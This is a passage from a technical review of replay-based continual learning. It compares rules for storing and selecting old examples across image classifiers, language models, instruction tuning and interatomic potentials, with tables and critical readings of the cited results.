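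Krutsylo picked the winner after seeing the results, so part of its lead may be due to chance. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) points out that changing only the random seed changes the starting weights, the training steps and the examples replayed. If 50 runs are equally good and their scores vary by chance along a bell curve, we should expect the best score to be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The next table compares that figure with the gaps he found, using the standard deviation of the uniform runs.

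| Data and buffer size | Uniform | Best of 50 | Gap (points) | Gap expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 35.97% | 38.30% | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 41.26% | 45.94% | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 46.05% | 49.77% | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Imagenette, 200 | 76.01% | 79.42% | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Imagenette, 500 | 82.21% | 84.58% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Imagenette, 1,000 | 83.47% | 87.01% | 3.5 | 8.1 |

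On average, the gaps are smaller than luck alone would produce. Only the one for 200 Imagenette images is clearly larger.

This check is rough because the 50 weightings in one repetition shared the same buffer contents, while the uniform runs did not, so the spread among the 50 could be smaller than the spread among the uniform runs. In one repetition that Krutsylo reports, uniform drawing reached 43.38% and the best weighting reached 46.97%. Luck would explain that gap if the standard deviation among the 50 were about 1.6 points, which is plausible because some of the weightings finished below 42%.

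Krutsylo also reports a paired t-test, which gave p = 0.0037 for CIFAR-10 with 500 images. But the test assumes that he chose the two methods before running them. If the weights had no effect, the best of the 50 weighted runs would still beat the single uniform run in all five repetitions 91% of the time. A fair test of whether the weights matter would train again with the winning weights and the same buffer but new random draws, and check whether the advantage remains.

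In one of the repetitions, Krutsylo compared trials that ended above 45% accuracy with trials that ended below 42%. The better trials had a lower mean loss on the stored examples, 0.742 against 0.815. A model that has learned more will usually have both higher accuracy and lower loss, however it got there, so this difference doesn't mean that a learner should draw low-loss examples. In the winning trial, the images with larger weights tended to have slightly higher losses.

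### Storing examples that differ

Rules for drawing examples can only choose from those in the buffer. The best-known rule for choosing what to store based on the model itself comes from *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (Aljundi, Lin and colleagues, 2019). The paper starts from the requirement that a step on new data should not raise the loss on any old example. For a small step, this holds if the new gradient is at most 90 degrees from each old example's gradient. Each old example therefore rules out half of the possible directions for the new gradient.

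A small buffer rules out fewer update directions than the full history would, so it permits some harmful steps. The best buffer permits the fewest. Two stored gradients in a plane leave 150 degrees of directions open if they are 30 degrees apart, but only 60 degrees if they are 120 degrees apart. Aljundi and colleagues therefore try to store examples whose gradients point in directions as different as possible.

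Solving this exactly takes too long for a large buffer, so they also give a fast approximation:

1. Compare a new example's gradient with those of ten random stored examples, and find the highest cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions). Add 1 to get its score c.
2. If the buffer has space, store the example with its score.
3. If the buffer is full, reject the example unless c is below 1, which means that its gradient points away from all ten.
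4. Otherwise, pick a stored example with a probability proportional to its own score C, and replace it with probability C/(C + c).

In their test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored images, this rule reached 33.6% accuracy, against 28.6% for random storage. But the random baseline was weak. Whenever ten new images arrived, it kept a random 1,000 of the 1,010, so only about 14% of the older images remained after the 200 steps of one task. At the end, the buffer held 849 images from the last task, 127 from the one before and 24 from the first three together. A reservoir would have held about 200 from each task.

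A better comparison is with reservoir sampling on MNIST streams in which one task had 2,000 images and the other four had 200 each. A reservoir of 300 places holds on average 214 images from the large task and 21 from each small one. Selecting images for gradient diversity gave an average accuracy of 78.0%, against 69.1% for the reservoir. Gradient diversity is therefore useful when a stream is imbalanced, although a buffer with equal places for each class would also correct the imbalance if the learner knows the classes.

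In 2023, Brignac and colleagues tested storage rules more widely, with several passes over each task. One rule, herding, stores the images whose average network features are closest to the class average. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images under three replay methods. DER also replays the model's earlier outputs, and ER-ACE computes the losses on new and old data separately.

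| Storage rule | Plain replay | DER | ER-ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 48.4% | 61.2% | 63.3% |
| Herding | 52.3% | 30.0% | 61.7% |
| Gradient diversity | 41.5% | 38.0% | 26.3% |

Herding was the best of the three with plain replay and the worst with DER, so a storage rule that works well with one training method can do poorly with another. Gradient diversity did worse than the reservoir in every column. With ER-ACE, gradient diversity had the lowest forgetting, only 1.0 point, because the model learned hardly anything after the first task. The buffer filled with images from that task, and the condition in step 3 rejected almost everything else.

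Choosing typical examples is also difficult because the network's features change as it learns, so an image close to its class average when it entered the buffer may be far from it later. *Uniform Herding* (2026) therefore chooses its examples again from the current features for every class seen so far. With a memory of 2,000 examples, it reached 44.0% accuracy and 17.2 points of forgetting, compared with 28.6% and 55.9 points for a fixed set of examples. iCaRL, which introduced herding to continual learning, reached 42.3% accuracy, so the older method already provided most of the accuracy gain over the fixed set.

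Random selection and herding are still standard baselines for choosing which examples to store (e.g. *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers*, 2026).

### Storing what improves predictions

*Prediction-Oriented Subsampling from Data Streams* (Mussati, Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that random storage looks good partly because the usual benchmarks are clean. Almost every image in MNIST or CIFAR-10 is useful for training, whereas a camera in a car records hours of empty road. The paper proposes storing the examples that would most reduce the model's uncertainty about the inputs it will have to handle later.

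The expected predictive information gain scores a candidate example by how much learning its label would reduce the model's uncertainty about a typical future input, averaged over the labels the model considers possible. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. Computing the score requires several versions of the model that all fit the data so far but may disagree elsewhere. For each possible label, the versions that predicted it well gain weight and the others lose it, which changes their combined prediction for the future input and the entropy of that prediction.

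Suppose there are two versions and two classes. For a future input, version 1 gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 and version 2 gives it 0.1. The combined prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of one bit. The table shows three candidates for storage.

| Candidate | Version 1 | Version 2 | Label | Loss | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The versions disagree | 0.9 | 0.1 | Class 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 bits |
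| Ambiguous image | 0.5 | 0.5 | Class 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Wrong label | 0.9 | 0.9 | Class 2 | 2.30 | 0 |

Learning the first candidate's label would move the weights of the two versions to 0.9 and 0.1, and the prediction for the future input to 0.82 or 0.18, depending on the label. The labels of the other two candidates wouldn't help distinguish the versions, so those candidates have no value. A rule based on loss would store the mislabeled candidate first and could not distinguish between the other two candidates.

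The score ignores the candidate's actual label by design. Choosing inputs without looking at their labels preserves the true relationship between input and label, while choosing by both, as every loss-based rule does, can distort it. Mussati and colleagues also tested a version that uses the actual label. It favoured examples that agreed with the model's existing predictions, and it performed worse.

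In these small experiments, the learner kept 100 images from Split MNIST or Split CIFAR-10, 20 from each of five tasks. The information-gain rule beat random storage on MNIST with an ordinary small network, and on both datasets with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on top of a pretrained image encoder. When a small neural network replaced the random forest, random storage was better. The information-gain score depends on how the model's versions agree and disagree across inputs, and neural networks often get this wrong even when their predictions are accurate. Mussati and colleagues also retrained the model after adding each example, which would take too long on a large stream.

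### A pretrained detector on fifteen datasets

Most of these tests started from small networks with little or no earlier training. In *Watch Your Step*, Hickok and Kudithipudi (2024) compared rules for storing and drawing examples on a large pretrained detector that finds objects in photographs from their names. They trained it on 15 specialised datasets in turn and measured how well it kept its general ability. The buffer held only images from the detector's original training, and each batch contained as many old images as new ones.

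They first removed images with a high detector loss from the buffer, while keeping at least 50 for each class. The best filter left 50,000 of more than 700,000 images. They then tried several rules for drawing images from this filtered buffer, including GRASP and SWIL. SWIL draws a class more often if it resembles the new images. The table shows mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding and naming objects correctly. The original training included Objects365, and LVIS contains many kinds of objects that were not in the buffer.

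| | Objects365 | LVIS | 15 new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 24.2 | 29.0 | 12.3 |
| No replay | 0.0 | 0.3 | 11.1 |
| All old images, drawn uniformly | 20.6 | 19.8 | 31.6 |
| Low-loss images, drawn uniformly | 21.8 | 23.8 | 33.2 |
| Low-loss images, GRASP | 22.5 | 24.9 | 33.6 |
| Low-loss images, SWIL | 22.5 | 24.9 | 33.6 |
| Low-loss images, GRASP and SWIL combined | 22.1 | 24.4 | 33.5 |
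| Low-loss images, ASER | 22.2 | 24.3 | 33.6 |

Without replay, the detector lost nearly all its general ability. Filtering the buffer raised the LVIS score by 4.0 points, and the best rules for drawing examples from it added another 1.1, so the choice of what to store mattered more here than how examples were drawn.

Part of the filter's gain may come from dropping labels that didn't match the rest, rather than from removing hard images as such. The old data came from two collections, and every image in one, Visual Genome, had at least ten times the loss of any image in the final buffer. Removing high-loss images therefore removed all of Visual Genome, which uses a much larger range of object names.

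Combining the two best rules for drawing stored images gave lower scores than either alone. Hickok and Kudithipudi suspect that each rule already narrows the choice, so together they leave too little variety. They found a similar weakness in ASER, which kept choosing among the 25 or so stored images closest to each new one. Not drawing the same image twice while training on one dataset helped slightly. With SWIL, it raised the Objects365 score from 21.8 to 22.1.

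They also tested whether new images with a low loss need any replay. Such images have small gradients, so learning them should cause little forgetting. For each new image below a loss threshold, the learner drew one fewer old image and reduced the weight of the replay loss.

| New images that triggered replay | Objects365 | LVIS | 15 new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.8 | 24.5 | 33.2 |
| 97% | 20.9 | 23.4 | 33.3 |
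| 85% | 18.7 | 21.7 | 32.5 |

Skipping replay for 3% of the new images lowered both general scores by about a point. That is a small effect, given that the same drawing rule with full replay averaged between 21.8 and 22.5 on Objects365 across different comparisons. The larger drop from skipping replay for 85% of the new images is convincing, and scores on the new datasets did not improve in return. A low loss on a new image shows that the model has little left to learn from it, but doesn't show that the model will keep its old abilities without replay.

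### When high-loss, low-loss or typical examples help

High-loss examples are most useful when the learner has a large archive of clean data and the model already fits most of it. Skipping the examples it fits then saves time, as it did for the house-number data in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. A small buffer removes this advantage because the model soon fits most of the stored examples, and those that still have a high loss are likely to be mislabelled or odd. In Harun and colleagues' comparison, replaying the highest-loss examples lowered accuracy by more than three points even when the learner could keep all the data. Storing the hardest images also lowered accuracy in Tong and colleagues' tests.

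Preferring low-loss examples makes more sense when choosing what to store than when choosing which stored examples to replay. Filtering the source before filling a small buffer is useful, especially if the source mixes collections of different quality. But the filter can also remove whole classes that are difficult for the model. Hickok and Kudithipudi guard against this by requiring at least 50 images per class, but no similar safeguard exists for data without class labels.

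Typical examples help most when memory or training time is short. Harun and colleagues cite a finding by Sorscher and colleagues that the easiest examples are best to keep from a small dataset and the hardest from a large one. Their own results fit this. With limited memory, always choosing the images closest to the class average beat always choosing the farthest by 1.0 points, but when the learner kept everything, the difference was only 0.1 points. GRASP did better than both by moving from the closest images to the farthest.

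This kind of typicality has no direct meaning for molecular energies, because the data have no classes to average over. The interference test in MIR needs only losses, so it would still apply. When a new batch of structures arrives, lADS could take a trial step on it and check where the loss rises in a random sample of old structures, including retired ones.

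## Rehearsal and selection in large pretrained models

Developers of language models, image-and-text models and general-purpose machine-learning potentials usually start with a model that has already been trained on a very large general data set, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further on narrower data, such as legal text or one family of battery materials. Rehearsal is still the main remedy for forgetting, but the pretraining data set is too large for a selection method to keep track of every old example.

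### What changes after pretraining

Suppose the old data are a thousand times as large as the new data. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of training, so recomputing the loss on every old example once would take as much computation as 333 training passes over the new data. Losses recorded during pretraining don't help much, because they would belong to a much less trained model. Smith, Valkov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Memory Replay for Continual Learning*, point out that a large model usually sees each pretraining example only once or a few times.

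Developers who can't get the old data can replay similar public text instead, or text that the model generates itself, as in the small experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models*.

Forgetting is also harder to measure, because the old "task" is everything the model could do before further training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that this training can weaken a model's factual knowledge, its handling of other languages, its ability to follow instructions, and the match between its confidence and its accuracy. A low loss on a sample of old text doesn't guarantee that the model has kept all of these.

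### How much old text a language model needs

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss on a document is the average, over the document's tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave each token. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss.

*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model was trained further on medical text, raising the share of general text in the training data from 0% to 50% steadily reduced both forgetting and how much the model learned about medicine.

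The training loss was misleading. It ended at about 2.10 with no replay, 1.68 with 30% and 1.47 with 50%, but the model with the lowest loss had learned the least medicine. Averaging the losses on medical and general text explains most of the drop. If medical text had a loss of 2.10 in every run, general text would need a loss of 0.84 to give 1.47 in an even mix, and these values predict 1.72 for the 30% mix. The 2023 version of lADS set its rehearsal share using a signal with the same weakness.

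*The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites a 2026 result by Kotha and Liang, who found that replaying general pretraining data could also improve performance on the new task, with data efficiency up to 2.06 times as high.

*FOREVER* (2026) lists when to replay old data and how strongly as the two basic design questions for language models. Training with a fixed share of old data settles both in advance, usually after trial runs. Several recent methods try to settle them during training, mostly based on how much the loss on old data has risen rather than how high it is.

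### Shifting replay toward the data being forgotten

Smith and colleagues assume that the learner can store everything but has limited computing time, as Cho and colleagues did for images. They treat the choice among old data sets as a bandit problem. Each data set is like a slot machine whose payout is the amount of forgetting found there, and the learner has to keep trying all of them to know which one currently has the highest payout.

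1. Draw a few examples from each old data set and measure how much their loss has risen since the model finished the previous task.
2. Move the running average for each data set 1% of the way toward the new measurement.
3. Turn the averages into probabilities. A data set with average forgetting μ gets a probability proportional to e^(μ/0.1).
4. Draw the replay examples by picking a data set with these probabilities and then a random example within it.
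5. Drop an equal number of new examples at random, so that the batch stays the same size.

If two data sets have average forgetting of 0.1 and 0.3, they get 12% and 88% of the replay places. The method reacts slowly because each update moves the running average only 1% of the way toward the latest value. After a sudden jump in forgetting, the average needs 69 steps to get halfway to the new level.

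The baseline replays data drawn uniformly from all past data, and both methods use old data for half of each batch. The experiments trained an image network on six collections of pictures in different styles, and LLaMA, a language model with seven billion weights, on five text data sets. In the table, a final loss of 0% means as good as retraining on everything, and 100% means no better than the pretrained model. Time is relative to retraining on everything.

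| | Images: final loss | Images: time | Text: final loss | Text: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 54.7% | 34.2% | 137.5% | 36.1% |
| Random replay | 30.4% | 34.6% | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| Adaptive replay | 23.7% | 36.1% | 12.9% | 45.8% |
| Adaptive replay, fewer steps | 26.7% | 34.3% | 14.6% | 36.8% |

For the last row, Smith and colleagues cut the number of training steps until the whole procedure, including the measurements, took about as long as training on new data alone. Adaptive replay still beat random replay, so here selection helped even at equal computing time.

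The gain depends on the data. On a sequence of synthetic images, the shortened version reached 35.4%, compared with 35.9% for random replay. The method did best on the five text data sets, which Smith and colleagues had chosen because their losses varied a lot after training. A method that moves replay between data sets can help most when some are forgotten much more than others.

### Letting old and new text compete

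Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, apply the same idea to single documents and drop the fixed share altogether. At each step they draw twice as many candidates as they need, half old and half new, and score them all with a version of reducible loss:

- score of a new document = current loss − loss of a specialist model that has trained only on the new data;
- score of an old document = current loss − loss of the original pretrained model.

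The model then trains on the highest-scoring half of the documents, regardless of their source. Suppose a new contract has a loss of 2.0 and the specialist's loss on it is 1.4, so it scores 0.6. An old article whose loss has risen from 1.5 to 1.9 since pretraining scores 0.4. Another old article, full of random serial numbers, scores zero because its loss is still 3.0, although selection by loss would take it first.

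All old documents score zero at the beginning, so training starts almost entirely on new data. Replay grows as forgetting appears.

When a 12-billion-parameter model learned legal text, its loss on general text rose by 0.071 with this method, 43% less than the 0.125 rise with a fixed 10% replay share, and it learned the legal text equally well. In German training, the replay share settled at 24% overall, with more replay for the categories that a model forgets most without it. Loss on general text rose much more evenly across categories than with fixed shares of 17% or 32%.

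Thede and colleagues also trained Alibaba's Qwen models. They did not have the pretraining data for these models, so they replayed another developer's. The loss on that general text again rose less than with fixed replay, but the advantage on ability tests was smaller. They attribute the smaller advantage to the substitute text matching poorly with what the Qwen models can do.

These comparisons all use equal numbers of trained tokens, so they leave out the compute used for scoring. Scoring two candidates for each one trained on adds about two thirds to the compute of a training step, and training the specialist adds more. Plain replay with a fixed mix and about twice as many trained tokens forgot slightly less than Replay on Demand but learned the new material less well.

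### Reviewing at growing intervals

Spaced repetition, the method behind many flashcard programs, can choose old examples without scoring candidates. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) schedules a next review for every example. When the model trains on an example, the method grades the example by its perplexity in that same forward pass. A poor grade resets the interval before the next review to one step. Over a run of good but not perfect grades, the intervals grow from 1 step to 6, 15, 38 and 95.

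These widening gaps resemble the ones lADS produces as it lowers an example's selection factor. However, lADS eventually drops the example, whereas here it is always reviewed again.

The experiment includes a direct test of selecting examples by loss. All the replay methods aimed for a mix of 20% old and 80% new text, and each drew examples within the two parts at random, by highest perplexity, or by review date. Two small language models were trained on recent changes to Wikipedia and then answered 500 questions about the older version.

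| | 1.1-billion-weight model | 3-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| New text only | 11.7% | 43.0% |
| Random replay | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Highest perplexity | 27.4% | not tested |
| Spaced review | 49.0% | 51.6% |

Choosing the old text with the highest loss scored only 2.2 points higher than choosing at random. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so this difference could easily be chance. Spaced review did far better than either.

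The size of that advantage is uncertain for two reasons. First, the questions follow the four-option format of MMLU, a standard test, so guessing would score 25%. A score of 11.7% is hard to explain by lost knowledge alone, and the model may have stopped answering in the expected form. Second, when no new examples are due, the scheduler fills their places with old ones. Spaced review may therefore have replayed more than 20% old text, which would help retention regardless of which examples were chosen.

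### Storing the most surprising examples

*SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) uses a small memory buffer, as in the image experiments. For each task, it computes the language model's loss on every training sequence and stores the sequences with the highest loss. The buffer holds 2% of all the data, with an equal number of places for each task.

They combine this with slow averaging of the weights. The pretrained weights stay frozen and all learning goes into small add-on matrices, a widely used technique called LoRA. There are two copies of these matrices. The fast copy learns in the usual way, and after each step the slow copy moves 0.5% of the way toward it:

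slow weights = 0.995 · old slow weights + 0.005 · fast weights.

A change in the fast weights that lasts ten steps moves the slow weights only 5% of the way toward the new values, while one that lasts a thousand steps moves them 99%. The slow weights, which make the final predictions, are therefore barely affected by brief swings toward the newest task.

Hazard and colleagues argue that forgetting has two additive causes, a buffer that misrepresents the old data and noise in the updates. Their argument for the second cause is shaky because their printed bound multiplies the noise by 1/(1 − 0.995), or 200, while in their explanation, averaging divides it by 200. Their experiments are better evidence.

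Researchers trained T5, an older language model from Google, on 15 text-classification tasks in sequence. Average accuracy at the end was 4.2% without replay, 69.1% with replay of examples chosen by reservoir sampling, 72.1% with replay of surprising examples, and 75.1% with replay of surprising examples and slow weights. Training on all the tasks together gave 76.3%.

Surprise explains only part of the three-point gap between reservoir sampling and surprise-based selection. The reservoir ignored task boundaries, so it stored unequal numbers of examples per task. When Hazard and colleagues stored an equal number of random examples per task and added them at the end of each task, the gap shrank. The table shows accuracy with 300 stored examples.

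| Old examples per new example | Random | Surprising | Random, slow weights | Surprising, slow weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 73.4% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 72.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| 1 to 8 | 69.1% | 70.7% | 71.0% | 72.7% |
| 1 to 16 | 66.6% | 68.4% | 68.3% | 69.4% |

Selecting examples by surprise adds about one point on average, slow weight averaging adds a little more, and replaying eight times as many examples adds about seven. Hazard and colleagues write that with slow weights the advantage of surprise reaches 2.48 points at the lowest replay rate, but their figures give 1.08. With a buffer of 150 examples instead of 300, random selection worked as well as selection by surprise.

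Even a small gain is unexpected, since storing the hardest examples hurt accuracy in Tong and colleagues' image tests. Giving each task an equal share of the buffer probably helps, as does scoring the whole text. When Hazard and colleagues scored only the label, accuracy fell to 61.2%, and they suspect that the buffer filled up with the few most surprising classes.

### Choosing from a growing pool of instructions

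Instruction data teach a model to answer requests, and new collections keep appearing. In *Adapt-∞*, Maharana, Yoon and colleagues (2024) trained a model that answers questions about images on five further collections in sequence, each time selecting 25,000 examples from the combined old and new data.

Plain random selection would underrepresent the smaller collections, because they range from 3,000 to 2.1 million examples. By the end, the pool holds about 3.9 million examples, so a random draw of 25,000 would include about 19 from the smallest collection. Adapt-∞ corrects this imbalance in four steps.

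1. Compute each example's gradient in a middle layer of the model and group examples with similar gradients. Maharana and colleagues found that these groups match skills, such as reading charts or answering in Chinese, better than groups based on the model's internal features do.
2. Divide the 25,000 places equally among the groups.
3. In each group, try four scores based on the model's errors and uncertainty, and use the one whose values are most evenly spread.
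4. Drop the top and bottom 5% of scores and sample evenly across the remaining range, so that easy, medium and hard examples all enter.

In its last step, Adapt-∞ uses the scores to select examples across the whole range of difficulty, unlike the methods in earlier sections that favour high loss.

A version that needs less compute also prunes the pool permanently. After each round, it removes the examples in each group whose internal features are most alike, taking more from the larger groups, until 100,000 remain. Unlike retirement in lADS, this pruning removes examples that have a near-copy and tends to keep rare ones.

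The forgetting rate in the table is the average percentage drop in each skill from one round to the next.

| Training data in each round | Forgetting rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New collection only | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| New collection plus a random 10% of old data | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| 25,000 at random from the pool | 2.1% | 47.2% |
| 25,000 by size of error | 12.2% | 43.9% |
| 25,000 by perplexity | 9.6% | 45.2% |
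| 25,000 by size of error, in skill groups | 1.5% | 49.1% |
| Adapt-∞ | 0.9% | 50.5% |
| Adapt-∞ with permanent pruning | 1.3% | 49.6% |

Each score, used alone on the whole pool, did worse than random selection because it favours some skills over others. Grouping raised accuracy with the error score by 5.2 points, and choosing a different score for each group added another 1.4. Balance between skills therefore accounts for most of the improvement. The main tests within groups compare scores with one another and not with a random draw, so the scores may matter even less than these results suggest.

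Adapt-∞ also took 116.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 21 for random selection, because it computes a gradient for every example in the pool. The pruned version took 56.4 hours. In 116.5 hours, random selection could have trained on about 139,000 examples per round instead of 25,000. Maharana and colleagues did not test random selection with that many examples.

### What selection does to later learning

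Most of these tests stop once the model has learned the last data set. In *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026) ask whether a selection rule that helps with the current task makes the next one harder.

In the two-weight model, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) fit example A equally well, but only (0, 1) also fits the next example, B. Similarly, two selection rules can reach the same score on the current task by moving the weights in different directions, and only one of those directions may suit the next task.

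Yang and colleagues compared data selection rules over five training stages: general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety. Each rule selected a quarter of the current stage's data, with no replay of earlier stages. The learning speed score measures early progress on the next stage.

| Selection rule | Current score | Learning speed, next stage | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
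| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 |
| Largest gradient | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 |
| Diverse examples | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 |
| Long-horizon rule | 61.4 | 0.67 | 3.9 |

The paper's own long-horizon rule adds bonuses for covering skills that earlier selections neglected and for matching a small set of likely future tasks, and it subtracts a penalty for repeatedly choosing the same kind of example.

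Selecting examples by highest loss gained 3.7 points on the current stage but nearly doubled forgetting. Yang and colleagues explain this by the direction of the updates. The most common direction accounted for 31% of the variation among the selected gradients with random selection and 58% with highest-loss selection. Repeated updates in one direction leave less room for later tasks, especially with LoRA, whose small matrices allow few independent directions.

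The explanation is plausible, but the numbers should be treated with caution. Yang and colleagues describe their model only as an open model of the "8B-class", and for some stages they list several possible data sets without saying which they used. They also call the task sequences "stylized", and the appendix describes an "intended implementation". Until someone repeats the study with named models and data, the study's results are better read as a well-specified hypothesis than as a measurement.

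### Replay or selection

For the studies that report enough numbers, the next table separates the effect of adding random old data from the effect of then replacing random choice with each study's selection method. The figures for Smith and colleagues are remaining losses, so lower is better, and their selection column uses the shortened version. For Hazard and colleagues, the selection column leaves out slow weights.

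| Test | New data only | Random replay | Selected replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and colleagues, 15 tasks | 4.2% | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Maharana and colleagues | 32.0% | 47.2% | 50.5% |
| Smith and colleagues, images (loss) | 54.7% | 30.4% | 26.7% |
| Smith and colleagues, text (loss) | 137.5% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Atreya and colleagues, smaller model | 11.7% | 25.2% | 49.0% |
| Atreya and colleagues, larger model | 43.0% | 46.2% | 51.6% |

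Random replay provides at least three quarters of the total gain in the first four rows and a little over a third in the last two, so most of the gain usually comes from replay itself.

The choice of selection rule matters more than whether one is used. Choosing old examples by high loss alone gained about one point in Hazard and colleagues' tests, made no measurable difference in Atreya and colleagues', and lowered accuracy in Maharana and colleagues'. The larger gains came from rules that balance examples across skills or choose them by how much their loss has risen since the model last performed well on them. The small-memory experiments with images showed a similar pattern.

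Few methods have been compared at equal computing time, which is a harder test, but Smith and colleagues' method passed it. Spaced review adds almost no computation because it uses losses that training already produces. Adapt-∞ took more than five times as long as random selection, so its advantage at equal time is unknown.

### Universal potentials and the old crystals

Universal machine-learning potentials are large chemistry models pretrained on calculations for materials that together contain most of the chemical elements. Researchers then fine-tune them for one material. Most of the pretraining structures are crystals whose atoms are near their resting positions, so these potentials tend to underestimate the energies and forces of distorted structures.

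In *An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such potential, SevenNet-0, on 1,000 structures of a solid battery electrolyte made of lithium, phosphorus, sulphur and chlorine, and compared four methods.

Plain fine-tuning trains on the new structures alone. Replay alternates each batch of new structures with an equal batch from a random tenth of the pretraining data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses no old data during fine-tuning. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered in pretraining:

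loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (w_i − w_i,old)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and F_i, the importance of weight i, is the average squared gradient of the old loss with respect to that weight. The fourth method, reEWC, combines replay with a weaker penalty.

The two-weight model shows that the EWC penalty and replay fail in different ways. Learning B without harming A requires w1 to fall to zero while w2 rises to one. EWC penalizes each change separately, even though together they leave A intact. Replaying A allows both changes, but it also lets the weights drift in any direction that the replayed examples don't constrain.

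All four methods fitted the new material well, but plain fine-tuning caused severe forgetting. On a tenth of the old data, the sum of the energy, force and stress errors was 0.87 with EWC and 0.58 with reEWC, about the same as before fine-tuning. Replay also kept the old error low, but it moved the weights as far as plain fine-tuning did. In simulations of lithium nitride, which is chemically very different from the new material, the replay model produced lithium atoms about 1 Å apart, which is unphysically close, while the reEWC model agreed with density functional theory.

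The composition of the replayed data also mattered. When Kim and colleagues replayed only compounds containing lithium, forgetting increased noticeably with replay alone but hardly changed with reEWC. Varied replay data seems to be important in chemistry too, as balance between skills was for Adapt-∞.

EWC computes its importance scores once, from the old data, and keeps them throughout training. It therefore protects old knowledge better than CoRe, whose scores soon stop reflecting earlier data. reEWC, which combines EWC with replay, took twice as long as plain fine-tuning, but no longer than replay alone.

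Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Bulk-oriented Universal Interatomic Potentials for Surfaces*, measured forgetting in ordinary units. They fine-tuned the MACE potential on 2,000 gold surface structures, with and without 200,000 randomly chosen pretraining structures. Their replay method uses a shared network with separate output layers for the old and new data.

| | Old crystals: energy (meV/atom) | Old crystals: forces (meV/Å) | Gold surfaces: energy (meV/atom) | Gold surfaces: forces (meV/Å) |
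|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11 | 73 | 12 | 55 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 302 | 216 | 1 | 21 |
| With replay | 27 | 111 | 2.8 | 28 |

Plain fine-tuning made the energy error on old crystals 27 times as large. Replay prevented most of this increase but made the model slightly less accurate on gold.

Replay also helped on materials that neither model had been fine-tuned on. For surfaces of silver, copper, platinum and iridium, the error in surface energy was 27 meV/Å² before fine-tuning, 88 after plain fine-tuning on gold, and 16 with replay. A model can evidently apply what it learned about gold surfaces to other metals if it retains what it had already learned about those metals.

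Hwang and colleagues estimate that their replay method takes about 100 times as long as plain fine-tuning, because it goes through all the old structures in every epoch. Kim and colleagues' method takes only twice as long as plain fine-tuning, because it draws one old batch for each new one. Over 400 epochs, it makes about 360,000 draws from roughly 160,000 stored structures, so each structure is drawn only two or three times.

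Both groups chose their old structures at random, so all of the retention in these experiments comes from replay, the penalty or both. Neither tested whether replaying the structures with the largest rise in error would do better.

Such a test would need consistent data. Hwang and colleagues warn that replay works poorly if the old and new calculations used different settings or different zero points for the energy, because the model then has to fit conflicting values for similar structures. Plain fine-tuning is less affected because the model doesn't have to keep fitting the old convention. A method like lADS could make the conflict worse by discarding the smaller dataset, usually the new one in fine-tuning, as inconsistent.
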